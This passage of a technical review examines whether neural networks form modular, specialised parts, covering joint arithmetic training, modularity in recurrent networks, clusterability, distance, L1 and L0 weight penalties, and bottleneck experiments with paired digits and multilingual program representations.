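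Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn separate solutions for different lengths. They may be right, but the sharing factor measures data, not parts of the network, and it could be low for two other reasons.

The simpler one comes from how the joint training set is made. Its examples are split evenly among the lengths, so it has to be large enough for the length that needs the most examples. Suppose one length needs 100 examples, another needs 900, and learning one doesn't interfere with learning the other. Separate training takes 1,000 examples. Joint training takes 1,800, because each length gets half of the set and one of them needs 900, so κ is 0.56. A value somewhat below 1 is therefore weak evidence that tasks compete. The even split cannot explain the value of 0.28, however, because with chain of thought, lengths 5 and 10 need about the same number of examples.

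The low value with chain of thought may have a different cause. When all sequences have the same length, each running total comes a fixed number of positions after the number it adds, so the transformer can learn to look back exactly that far. When lengths vary, this distance varies too, so the transformer must also learn to find the right number. It could therefore need much more data even if it uses a single adder for every length. The weight masks of Csordás and colleagues could show whether the solutions are separate. They would be if deleting the weights needed for length 5 did not impair performance on length 10.

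### Which arithmetic tasks help each other

Different sequence lengths are versions of one task. When the tasks themselves differ, the benefit of training them together depends on which ones are paired. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) describes small transformers trained on nested expressions built from several operations: maximum (MAX), minimum (MIN), median (MED), addition (ADD), multiplication (PROD) and alternating addition and subtraction (NADD). Answers to the last three were modulo n. The models wrote out intermediate steps. For each task or combination of tasks, the researchers found the smallest model that could learn it, defined as the size at which accuracy reached 80% of its maximum.

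On their own, MAX and MIN required the smallest models and ADD and NADD the largest. PROD was hard when the modulus was prime and easier when it was not. Joint training changed the size required as follows:

| Training | Smallest model that learns the harder task |
|---|---|
| ADD with PROD, modulus not prime | 3.6 times smaller on average |
| PROD with MAX, prime modulus | 3.3 times smaller on average |
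| MAX and MED first, then a gradual change to ADD alone | 7 times smaller |
| ADD with NADD | No reduction |
| ADD with PROD, prime modulus | No reliable change |
| PROD with ADD and MAX, prime modulus | About 1.3 times larger |

The researchers found a similar benefit on a task that didn't involve numbers. They trained models to combine permutations of six objects, in which the first three and the last three never mix. When they added tasks that dealt with only one half at a time, the model needed was five to six times smaller by their main measure. The gap was smaller by another of their figures. The jointly trained model passed 90% accuracy with 1,100 parameters, while the model trained without the added tasks needed 1,900.

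A model trained on several operations might do better simply because it sees more examples. To check this, the researchers trained one set of models on only the sums of 900 triplets of numbers, and another on the sum, maximum and median of the same triplets. With early stopping, the jointly trained models reached 100% accuracy on new sums, while those trained only on sums reached about 50%. Longer training closed this gap, but learning sums alone still required more parameters. The extra labels clearly helped, although the joint models also had three times as many examples in total.

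Both and colleagues explain the results by the properties of numbers that each task makes useful. With a modulus of 20, whether a sum or a product is even depends only on which of the inputs are even. A network that represents whether each input is even can therefore rule out half of the possible answers to either kind of problem. This doesn't work with a modulus of 19, where adding two even numbers can give an odd result (10 + 10 leaves a remainder of 1). This fits the finding that multiplication helps addition only when the modulus is not prime. MAX helps differently, by requiring the network to represent the order of the numbers.

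The embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to its input symbols, are consistent with this account. In models trained on PROD, or on PROD and ADD together, even and odd numbers formed separate groups. Models trained only on ADD showed little structure. Training on NADD produced a different, clear structure, but models trained on ADD and NADD together had neither arrangement. ADD and NADD use similar procedures but seem to need different representations of the numbers.

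The researchers then removed the arithmetic by shuffling the answers in the addition table. If MAX and MED help because they teach the network about numbers, they should not help with a table that has nothing to do with numbers. They made it harder. The combined model needed about twice as many parameters as one trained on the shuffled table alone, and it never learned the table well. (The paper gives its best accuracy on the shuffled sums as 60% in one place and about 20% in another.)

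Another comparison gave the same kind of addition problem to two three-layer models, one trained only on sums (SUM, which the study also calls ADD) and the other on MAX, MED and SUM. In the final layer, attention contributed slightly more in the model trained on three operations, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the feedforward step contributed less, by 0.34. These differences are small enough that the two models' values overlapped heavily. The attention patterns differed more visibly. In the examples shown, the model trained on three operations attended to the digits it was about to add, while the model trained only on sums attended mostly to brackets and other structural symbols.

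These results are strong evidence that joint training helps performance when the tasks suit each other. They also show that joint training changes what the shared embeddings contain. The operations had to share the embeddings, because they all read the same numbers through them. It is still unclear whether they share anything later in the network. The models may contain one adder that several tasks use, or separate circuits that benefit from the same well-organised inputs.

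In the transfer experiments, a model trained on ADD and PROD and then on ADD alone exceeded 95% accuracy, while a model of the same size trained only on ADD reached about 15%. Some benefit of the joint training therefore remained in the weights, but it could be in the embeddings, the later layers or both. Copying only the embeddings into a new model would show how much they contribute. If the new model still had to be as large as one trained only on ADD to learn the task, the benefit would lie elsewhere in the network.

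### Simultaneous and incremental training

None of the arithmetic results measure modularity. The most direct measurements come from recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares networks trained on a single task, on several tasks at once, and on tasks introduced one after another. Networks trained on several tasks were more modular than those trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Incremental training produced the most modular networks. These networks also lost less performance when researchers removed some of their connections.

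In an earlier experiment on capacity, *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network* (Wu and Gu, 2024) trained networks of 64, 32, 25 and 16 units on different numbers of tasks from the set of 20 that Yang and colleagues used. It measured modularity with a version of Newman's Q that accounts for the direction of recurrent connections and uses the absolute values of their weights. Modularity rose with the number of tasks in networks of 25 or 16 units but had no apparent relation to it in the larger networks. At 64 units, networks trained on only three tasks were about as modular as the others, but at 16 units they were clearly less modular.

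This may still be consistent with the argument that scarce units lead to sharing, because Q describes wiring, and a densely connected group of units can serve many tasks. Wu and Gu suggest that modular structure lets a network reuse its limited circuits. If so, a small network could become more modular while sharing more across tasks, much as the memory ring of Driscoll and colleagues serves two tasks. Testing this would require switching off the groups of units and checking which tasks the network performs worse on.

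The networks with 25 and 16 units had trouble learning the tasks, so the large and small networks differed in performance as well as size. Q depends on the sizes of the weights, so a simpler possible explanation is that the small networks may have developed a few very strong connections that raised Q without forming useful modules. Comparing each network with a copy whose weights are shuffled would show whether the arrangement of the weights matters. Each condition also had only five runs.

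In a separate experiment, Wu and Gu varied when connections appeared. Some networks of 84 units began with no connections and gained ten every 500 batches until they had 800, while others had 800 from the start. The growing networks were more modular whether the placement rule favoured short connections, placed them at random or mixed the two. Since the final number of connections was the same, sparsity alone cannot explain the difference. But growth changes the network as well as its training, so this result should be kept separate from the effect of introducing tasks one after another.

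Training on tasks in sequence seems to make the wiring more modular under gradient descent too, which partly answers a question left open by the work on simulated evolution. The reason is unclear. Earlier tasks may occupy some of the connections and leave others for later tasks, which would produce separate parts, or later tasks may build on groups of units that formed earlier, which would produce shared modules. Both would raise Q, but deleting a group that formed early should impair later tasks only if they build on it.

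Modular wiring may be useful in its own right. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the pattern of connections from trained networks, reset the weights, and found that the pattern improved later learning, particularly when capacity was limited. This is evidence that modules can help performance, but it doesn't show that the benefits of joint training generally come from modules. The arithmetic models benefited from joint training even though no modules were demonstrated in them.

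Shi and colleagues measured modularity by function rather than wiring. They trained a feedforward network to compute a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) from the same pair of numbers, with no separate branches for the five calculations. They then estimated how much each weight mattered to each calculation and scored each of the three hidden layers, giving higher scores to layers whose important weights served fewer calculations. After ordinary joint training, the median scores over 30 runs were only 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. Keeping only the quarter of the weights most important to one calculation did not fully preserve that calculation.

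Joint training alone therefore left these networks with weakly specialised parts, even though the tasks included several distinct operations. Adding a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights raised the deepest hidden layer's score to 0.88, while the first layer stayed comparatively unspecialised. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the penalty caused most of the separation.

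## Experiments with penalties on weights

The penalty that separated the five arithmetic calculations applied to the absolute size of every weight, without reference to groups, tasks or modules. Other penalties target modules more directly. One rewards a network for keeping its weights inside groups the researcher has chosen, and another penalizes longer connections more heavily. Both reliably change the wiring, but the evidence that they also separate functions is weaker than for the plain sparsity penalty.

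### Rewarding weight inside chosen groups

Researchers have trained networks to score well on clusterability measures for several years. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), a regulariser of this kind made feedforward networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simple version. They divide the units on each side of a weight matrix into k matching groups and compute

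C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

total loss = prediction loss − λC

C is 1 when no weight crosses between groups and about 1/k when group membership makes no difference. Because the weights are squared, a large crossing weight lowers C much more than a small one. Hidden neurons are interchangeable before training, so they can be assigned to groups arbitrarily.

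The clusterability loss strongly affects wiring. The smallest Pythia language model, with 70 million parameters, scored 0.24 with four groups, which is about chance. After two epochs of fine-tuning with this loss, it scored 0.97. With eight groups, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.95.

Even a score of 0.97 leaves some signal passing between groups. With four equal groups, three quarters of the weights connect different groups, so at this score a typical weight between groups is about a ninth as large as one inside a group. But because there are three times as many of them, the signal a neuron receives from other groups is still about 19% as large as the signal from its own group, assuming its inputs are independent and vary equally. A signal of that size could carry a good deal of information.

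The researchers changed their minds about whether the groups also take on different jobs. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2025, they wrote that the method helps models learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". In the third version, from July 2025, they still claim that circuits get smaller, but they no longer claim that the groups specialise, and they conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

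The evidence for smaller circuits comes from networks that classify images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that did not contribute to the answer and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than circuits in the modular one. Shrinking the weights that cross between groups cannot by itself explain this difference, because there are too few of them. The researchers count 1,024 among the network's 271,424 parameters. Four equal groups in a layer joining 64 units to 64 others should give 3,072, but that is still only 1.1% of the network. The difference probably arises because most of the parameters lead into the first 64 hidden units, so a circuit that needs only one group can drop all the weights that feed the others.

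A network can have smaller circuits without having specialised groups. In one comparison, about 30% of examples needed all four groups in the ordinary network, against about 1% in the modular network. That would happen if each group handled its own classes, or if each group could handle most classes alone. On handwritten digits, single groups did contain nearly complete circuits for various digits.

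The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The penalty completely disconnected its groups from one another but did not change its algorithm. The network still represented the numbers as waves of particular frequencies, much as ordinary transformers do on this task.

The results for language models are less clear. For GPT-2 small, the researchers counted how many of the four groups could answer each example alone. According to the main text, only one or two groups usually could in the modular model, while three or four often could in the ordinary one. But an appendix describes the same counts as the number of groups that failed alone, which reverses the finding. In another test, no group in the modular GPT-2 could answer alone for about 80% of the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. These results do not settle whether GPT-2's groups specialised.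 In a Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialise by topic, and the modular model performed worse than the ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may divide the network at the wrong level of detail.

### Charging for long connections

Brain-inspired modular training applies to gradient descent the idea behind the connection costs in simulated evolution. It places each layer's neurons along a line, stacks the lines, and adds this penalty to the loss:

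λ × Σ |w| × (A × sideways distance + y)

Here y is the fixed distance between layers, and the sideways distance is a fraction of the network's width. In several experiments, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y = 0.1. A weight of 1 between a neuron and the one directly above it then adds 0.1 to the penalty, and a weight of 1 that crosses the full width adds 2.1. Setting A to zero leaves an ordinary L1 penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

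Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but cannot move a badly placed neuron, so the method also swaps neurons' positions. Every 200 steps, it takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with a neuron in the same layer, choosing the swap that most reduces the penalty. The neurons keep their connections, so the network's outputs don't change.

The method worked well on a task with two unrelated halves. The network received four numbers and had to compute

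y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The network split into two groups, each connected to one output and the two inputs which that output needs. As in the noise experiments with four functions, separate inputs mean that the groups also have separate functions. The same penalty produced sharing when the outputs had terms in common. A network that had to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ended up with only three active neurons in one of its layers, one for each square.

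Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as absent or modest. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other classification tasks. On three formula tasks, the error remained small but rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, which could matter to anyone who needs precise predictions.

Modular addition again produced wiring modules that didn't correspond to separate jobs. A feedforward network learned to add modulo 59 and formed three parallel groups, two of which arranged the numbers in circles and one in a bow tie. Removing any one group reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so each group probably supplied only part of the evidence for every answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but removing one of three reliable voters wouldn't change the result.

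In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks that learned the 20 cognitive tasks of Yang and colleagues. They arranged 400 hidden neurons in a square grid and penalised every weight by its absolute size, with a larger penalty for weights between hidden neurons that were farther apart. After training, about 100 neurons mattered to the tasks. The researchers clustered these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. Neurons in the same cluster were neighbours much more often than in 10,000 random rearrangements of the same neurons. In networks trained with only an L1 penalty or no penalty, they were neighbours about as often as in the random rearrangements.

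This is good evidence that the penalty puts neurons with similar functions close together. Recurrent networks form functional clusters on these tasks without the penalty, so the result does not show that the penalty separates functions. It also cannot show that the L1 networks lacked modular wiring. Without a penalty on distance, a neuron's place in the grid is arbitrary, so a test of position would miss even perfectly separate groups. Newman's Q would be a fairer measure because it ignores position, and removing one cluster at a time would show whether the clusters do separate jobs.

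The distance penalty seems to harm performance little more than an L1 penalty does. In the grid, networks trained with the distance penalty had lower error than L1 networks with the same number of active neurons. When the researchers placed the neurons in a line, or used 84 harder tasks, the two penalties gave a similar trade-off between error and active neurons. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a later extension to reinforcement learning, identifies functional modules in a separate step after training, which is sensible because a network's wiring often doesn't match its function.

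### Charging for every weight

The network of Shi and colleagues receives two seven-bit numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 127. It has seven outputs for each of the five calculations, or rules, and each answer is the last seven bits of the result. In between are three fully connected layers of 300 ReLU units. The researchers generated 5,000 pairs of numbers, used half of them for training, and trained 30 networks in each condition. The loss was

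total loss = average error over the five rules + l × Σ mean(|w|^γ)

The sum runs over the weight matrices, and the main experiments used γ = 1, which is an L1 penalty. (A tiny constant added to |w| makes almost no difference.)

To find the weights that matter to a rule, the researchers set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured the squared change in that rule's outputs. In each matrix, they selected the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero. They then set all the unselected weights to zero at once and tested the resulting subnetwork on all five rules. This final test matters because weights that look unimportant one at a time can be important together.

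They also scored how specialised the selected weights were. Let pᵣ be the share of a weight's measured importance that belongs to rule r. The weight's score is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. A layer's score, M, is the average of its weights' scores, z, with more important weights counting for more. To track M during training, the researchers used a gradient-based estimate of importance that takes less compute.

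A penalty of strength l = 5 raised the deepest layer's median score from 0.28 to 0.88, while the second layer levelled off at an intermediate value and the first stayed low. At l = 1, the second and third layers reached only 0.44 and 0.48. At l = 10, the deepest layer scored 0.87, no higher than at l = 5. A weight would score 0.28 if its importance were split evenly among about 2.4 rules, and 0.88 if it were split evenly among about 1.1.

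The subnetworks improved too. At l = 5, they were much smaller than without the penalty and nearly as accurate on their own rules as the full network. In a related experiment, the smallest subnetwork for a(a+b) contained only 1.1% of the weights. Accuracy on the other rules fell less than one might expect, partly because Shi and colleagues count correct bits, and guessing gets about half of them right. Guessing sometimes does better than that, since the second-lowest bit of a square is always 0.

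The researchers obtained similarly selective subnetworks with logical rules, pairs of digit images and a small transformer. They trained all these networks with the penalty, so the results extend the finding that selective subnetworks exist but add nothing to the comparison with ordinary training.

The first layer scores low despite a stronger penalty on each weight. The formula averages within each matrix, and the first matrix has only 4,200 weights, compared with 90,000 in the deepest hidden one, so the penalty on each first-layer weight is about 21 times as strong. Shi and colleagues suggest that early features serve many rules and that later layers make them easier to separate.

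A simpler explanation is that each rule has its own output units, and the penalty also thins the weights that lead to them. Once a unit in the last hidden layer connects to the outputs of only one rule, all its incoming weights matter only to that rule. Researchers could test this by using a single set of outputs for all the rules and an extra input that indicates which rule to apply. Csordás and colleagues used that arrangement, and addition and multiplication still separated to some extent in the middle layers. If the deepest layer in such a network no longer became specialised under the penalty, the separate outputs would explain most of the effect.

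### L1 and L2 penalties

At l = 5, L1 and a penalty with γ = 0.5 both produced small, selective subnetworks. With L2 (γ = 2), the subnetworks were larger and less accurate on their own rules, and the deeper layers were less specialised. L1 pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, so small weights can reach zero. The force of L2 is proportional to the weight, so it weakens as the weight shrinks.

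In the copying network described earlier, both layouts have the same L2 penalty, but the sum of absolute weights is 4 in the separate layout and 5.66 in the mixed one, so an L1 penalty could push training towards the separate layout. However, Qian and colleagues found that L1 alone did not produce separate groups in a linear network.

The experiment may also exaggerate the difference, because the same value of l does not make the two penalties equally strong. A weight of 0.05 contributes 0.05 to the L1 sum but only 0.0025 to the L2 sum. Comparing networks with equal accuracy over a range of strengths would be fairer.

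Making one task more important is a poor substitute for either penalty. Shi and colleagues multiplied one rule's error by five in penalised networks. Accuracy improved on all five rules when they emphasised multiplication or a(a+b). Emphasising either square improved accuracy on that square but reduced it on average for the other rules, and emphasising addition reduced it for every rule. The subnetworks were more selective in the two cases where every rule improved, so the losses in the other cases do not seem to come from too much specialisation.

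### Recombining the parts

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the subnetworks could be rearranged to compute a(a+b) without retraining. In one version, the addition subnetwork computed a+b, the researchers rounded its outputs to bits, and the multiplication subnetwork received those bits and a. In the other, separate subnetworks computed a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added the results. At l = 5 and l = 10, both versions were at least as accurate on average as the original network's outputs for a(a+b).

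This shows that a small subnetwork can do arithmetic on another subnetwork's output. It is weaker evidence of how the original network is organised. Any network with outputs for sums and products can compute a(a+b) in two passes, by feeding its answer for a+b back in as an input, even if its internal parts are completely mixed. Recombination also worked without the penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger. The missing baseline is to run the full network twice. If it did as well as the recombined subnetworks, the penalty's contribution would be to make the reusable parts small.

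### When sparse parts can be recovered

A mathematical argument in the same paper gives conditions under which an L1 penalty identifies exactly the features that each task needs. It starts from a linear model:

Y = XB + E

Each column of X is a candidate feature, each column of B holds one task's coefficients, and E is noise. Most of the coefficients are zero, and the aim is to find the ones that are not. L1 regression finds them, with the right signs, under five conditions:

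- Each task uses only a few of the features, and all features have the same scale.
- The features a task uses are not close to being combinations of one another.
- The noise is only weakly correlated with any feature.
- Every coefficient that matters is large enough to survive the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
- The features a task uses do not predict its unused features too well, and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the noise.

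The last condition is the most demanding. Suppose a task uses two uncorrelated features with positive coefficients, and an unused third feature has a correlation of ρ with each of them. The condition then holds only if 2ρ is less than 1, so it fails at a correlation of 0.6, and L1 may select the third feature too. This fits the suggestion that early layers are hard to divide, because features computed directly from the same two inputs tend to be correlated.

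For γ below 1, a condition on the curvature of the loss replaces the last condition, and the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that the correct set of features is a local minimum, which training may not reach. For γ above 1, the penalty does not produce exact zeros, so there may be no clear line between used and unused features.

Applying this to a trained network requires assuming that the network behaves almost linearly around its trained weights, even after the researchers switch off many weights at once. Used and unused weights must also differ clearly in importance, and the cutoff must fall in the gap between them. Selecting the top quarter does not ensure this. The model also gives each task its own coefficients from the start, so it describes output weights much better than hidden weights that several tasks share. Shi and colleagues present the argument as conditional, and it better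 explains why L1 can pick out a task's features than why hidden computations would separate.

### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

The strictest form of sparsity is a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights, called an L0 constraint. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code under such a limit. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense networks and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, keeping about one in four.

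The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. The small circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and deleting them from the full model badly impaired its performance on the same tasks.

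Some circuits are simple enough to describe completely. The one for closing strings has nine connections. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The prediction was correct, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

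These tests examine one task at a time. They show that each task depends on a small part of the network, but they do not establish a double dissociation. The components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so the same components may well take part in other behaviour. Gao and colleagues report that in more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. This makes a network easier to interpret but doesn't show that the weights form separate modules.

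Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. With the total size fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both the circuits and the model's performance. But Gao and colleagues still found it difficult to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between their activations. Changing a feature in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, could then change the dense model's output in the expected direction. They describe these results as preliminary.

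### Why separate wiring can leave jobs mixed

The studies used different tasks and measures, so a comparison can only be rough.

| Penalty | Cost in performance | Change in wiring | Change in function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterability loss | No overall loss on most models tested, but a worse Gemma model | Share of squared weight inside four groups rose from 0.24 to 0.97 in Pythia | No clear specialisation, though circuits in image classifiers were smaller |
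| Weight times length | Half a point on digit images, and up to 11 times the error on formulas | Visible groups of neighbouring neurons | Separate jobs when the tasks had separate inputs, one joint job in modular addition |
| L1 on all weights | Unclear, because the subnetwork scores are relative to each network's own accuracy | Much smaller subnetworks for each rule | Specialisation in the deepest layer rose from 0.28 to 0.88 |
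| L0 limit | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same ability | About one weight in 1,000 remains | Small circuits that are necessary and sufficient for their own tasks |

The clusterability loss has the largest effect on structure and the smallest on function. An image classifier with a hidden layer in four disconnected groups shows how this can happen. Each group might recognise its own classes; each might recognise every class, so that the four are copies of one another; or each might collect part of the evidence for every class. C is 1 in all three cases because no weight crosses between groups. Ablation would distinguish them, because removing a group would ruin accuracy on a few classes in the first case, do little in the second, and reduce accuracy on every class in the third. The digit classifiers showed some duplication, and the three groups for addition modulo 59 divided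 the evidence.

The arrangement the network learns then depends on the weights outside the penalty. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the layers after the divided one could combine evidence from all four groups without increasing the penalty. In GPT-2, the penalty covered the weights leading into the feedforward blocks, so attention could still carry information freely between groups. Under these conditions, training favors giving each group its own task only if doing so lowers the prediction loss.

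Penalizing connections throughout the network helps produce modules when the tasks have separable inputs or outputs. In the network with two unrelated formulas, any division other than by task would have needed extra connections, so the wiring with the lowest penalty was also divided by task. The five arithmetic rules use the same inputs but have separate outputs, and there the separation appeared mainly next to the outputs. In modular addition, every answer depends on both numbers and there is only one task, so a penalty on connections cannot divide the network by task.

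This suggests a direct test of the clusterability loss. Researchers could assign each class to a group and extend the penalty to the output weights that connect a group to another group's classes. If double dissociation then appeared with little loss of accuracy, the earlier failure would have come from leaving the output weights unpenalized. However, someone would have to choose the division in advance, which is easy for ten classes of photographs and much harder for the abilities of a language model.

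## Experiments with bottlenecks and limited capacity

Sparse transformers had a limit on the number of nonzero weights, and training determined which weights those were. With a bottleneck, the designer chooses where to put the limit. Researchers use the word "bottleneck" for several things.

Some experiments limit the connections between a network's parts, some force all the information through a narrow layer, and some use a network with too little capacity for its tasks.

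These limits can affect modularity in different ways. In the small network that computes a+b and ab, having too few hidden units rules out the split layout, while a narrow channel between the halves makes it hard for either half to use the other's results. A narrow layer alone favors neither layout, since its units can carry the sum and the product separately or mixed.

### Two digits and one bit

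Béna and Goodman designed a task that a divided network can solve with almost no communication. The network receives two handwritten digits and has to report one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if one is odd and one is even. Two modules could therefore process one digit each and send each other a single bit indicating whether their own digit is odd.

Each of the two modules was a small recurrent network with dense internal connections, and the researchers varied the number of connections between them. In the first experiment, each module had 25 neurons, so the number of connections each way could range from 1 to 625. Each module received only its own digit and had its own outputs, and the network's answer came from the module with the largest output value.

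The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new network to identify each digit from the activity of a single module. For ablation, they trained one readout to identify the digits from both modules, then masked one module and recorded how much accuracy each digit lost. For correlation, they compared a module's activity on pairs of examples that shared one digit. A module that responds only to the first digit should show similar activity whenever that digit is the same, whatever the second digit is.

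They rescaled each measure so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. A module's preference, F₀ or F₁, is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialisation is

F = ½ |F₀ − F₁|

Suppose a probe on one module identifies the first digit correctly 91% of the time and the second 28% of the time. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the preference is 0.7. If the other module has a preference of −0.7, F is 0.7. If both modules prefer the same digit equally strongly, F is 0.

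On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Newman's Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. In this network, a Q of 0.4 still allows 69 connections in each direction, which can carry much more than the one bit needed to tell whether a digit is odd.

The networks with the fewest connections also performed worst. Their accuracy was about 60%, close to the 55% that a network would score if it read both digits perfectly but guessed which one to report. So the modules were most specialised in networks that had hardly learned to coordinate. This doesn't undermine the finding that moderate structural modularity is not enough, but it makes extreme sparsity look like a less attractive way to get specialised modules.

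A low score here means that the modules shared information after processing their images separately. Each module received the pixels of only one digit, so any information it had about the other digit must have come through the connections. The ablation measure may not distinguish this from shared image processing either. If it masks only the activity that reaches the readout, a module that has already received the other digit's identity can still supply it.

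### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Béna and Goodman then varied the size of the modules, the number of connections between them and how often the two digits were equal. When the digits usually matched, the modules did not specialise, because knowing one digit was nearly enough to know the other. Specialisation was stronger when the researchers replaced the digits with letters and drew the two letters from different subsets of the alphabet. Learning to read one subset then helps less with reading the other, and a single module needs more capacity to read both.

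When each module received its own digit, the number of connections between them had the largest effect on specialisation. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much lower and depended mainly on the number of neurons. In that case, it appeared at about the size where one module could no longer recognise both digits by itself. The smaller role of connections makes sense, because removing them cannot keep information separate when both modules already receive it.

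Adding a narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the final output also increased specialisation overall. The researchers suggest that the narrow layer leaves less of the computation to the output stage, so the modules have to do more of it. This would explain why a layer that does not favour separate units can still encourage separate modules before it.

Modules that fed one common output specialised more than modules with separate outputs. With separate outputs, the networks often developed one module that made every decision and another that supplied context. These networks scored low on specialisation because the deciding module needed information about both digits. The researchers acknowledge that deciding and supplying context are different jobs, but their measures detect only a division by digit.

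### Specialisation within a single trial

Béna and Goodman ran networks with separate inputs and a common output for several time steps on each pair of digits, and measured specialisation at every step. When the images stayed the same throughout, each module specialised in its own digit until the modules began to communicate. In well-connected networks, specialisation then fell at once and stayed at its new level. Their explanation is that one exchange was enough because all the information was available from the start.

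To check this, they added fresh noise to the images at every step, which gave the modules new information to exchange. With this change, specialisation kept falling after the initial drop, especially when the noise was strong.

In a third version, each digit emerged from the noise at a random time. While only one digit was visible, the module that normally handled the other digit began to represent the visible one too. It switched to its own digit once that digit appeared, but specialisation declined again as information passed between the modules. These shifts were faster with 100 connections than with one. A measurement taken only at the last step could therefore show modules that represent both digits, even if they processed the digits separately early on.

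### One function in eight languages

In the digit networks, limited capacity led to separation. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect it to lead to sharing when the training data repeat themselves. Suppose the same function occurs in programs written in 20 languages, and representing it takes 10 dimensions of activation, plus another 5 for the details of each language. A network that keeps a separate copy of the function for every language needs 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions. A network that represents the function once needs 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. If the function and the language are independent, representing them separately loses no information, because the two parts together determine the whole.

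The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with three functions and eight languages. Each function is a rule for generating strings of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One function usually makes every third symbol the sum of the previous two modulo 3, and another rarely repeats a symbol. A language then converts the string into tokens, using a token common to all languages 80% of the time and one of its own 20% of the time, and inserts runs of blanks. The network receives only the resulting tokens and learns to predict the next one.

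The researchers trained two kinds of transformer on these data, with three random seeds each. One kind let each position attend to everything before it, while the other limited attention to the position itself and the seven before it. Both ended within 0.001 nats of the lowest possible loss, but the model with the short window had to relay information from further back through the positions in between, one layer at a time.

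To see what the models relayed, the researchers gave them a 36-token description followed by four blanks. The description's tokens identified the function and the language. The researchers then blocked attention to the description, so later predictions could draw only on what the models had stored at the blanks. They also edited this stored activity.

To turn function f into function g, for example, they averaged the stored activity over many prompts that used g, subtracted the average for f, and added the difference to the stored activity of the prompt they wanted to change. They left prompts in that prompt's language out of the averages. If an edit computed from seven languages works in the eighth, the function must have a similar representation in all of them. They computed edits that change the language in the same way, leaving out prompts that used the same function as the prompt being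 changed.

They used these edits in three tests. *Transport* replaces the function in a prompt that already specifies one. *Installation* supplies a function to a prompt that specifies only the language. *Composition* supplies both, using two edits computed separately. The table gives the probability of the target function after each edit, estimated from the models' predictions. With three functions, chance is 0.33.

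| Test | What the prompt specifies | Eight-position window | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Function and language | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Installation | Language only | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Composition | Neither | 0.95 | 0.33 |

A stricter test required the model to apply the function correctly on three short continuations and to predict tokens from the right language. The short-window model passed this composition test in 99% of trials, and the full-attention model in 9%. Edits in random directions did not work in either model. The results were much the same with 16 blanks instead of four, when no position after the blanks in the short-window model could attend to the description even without the block.

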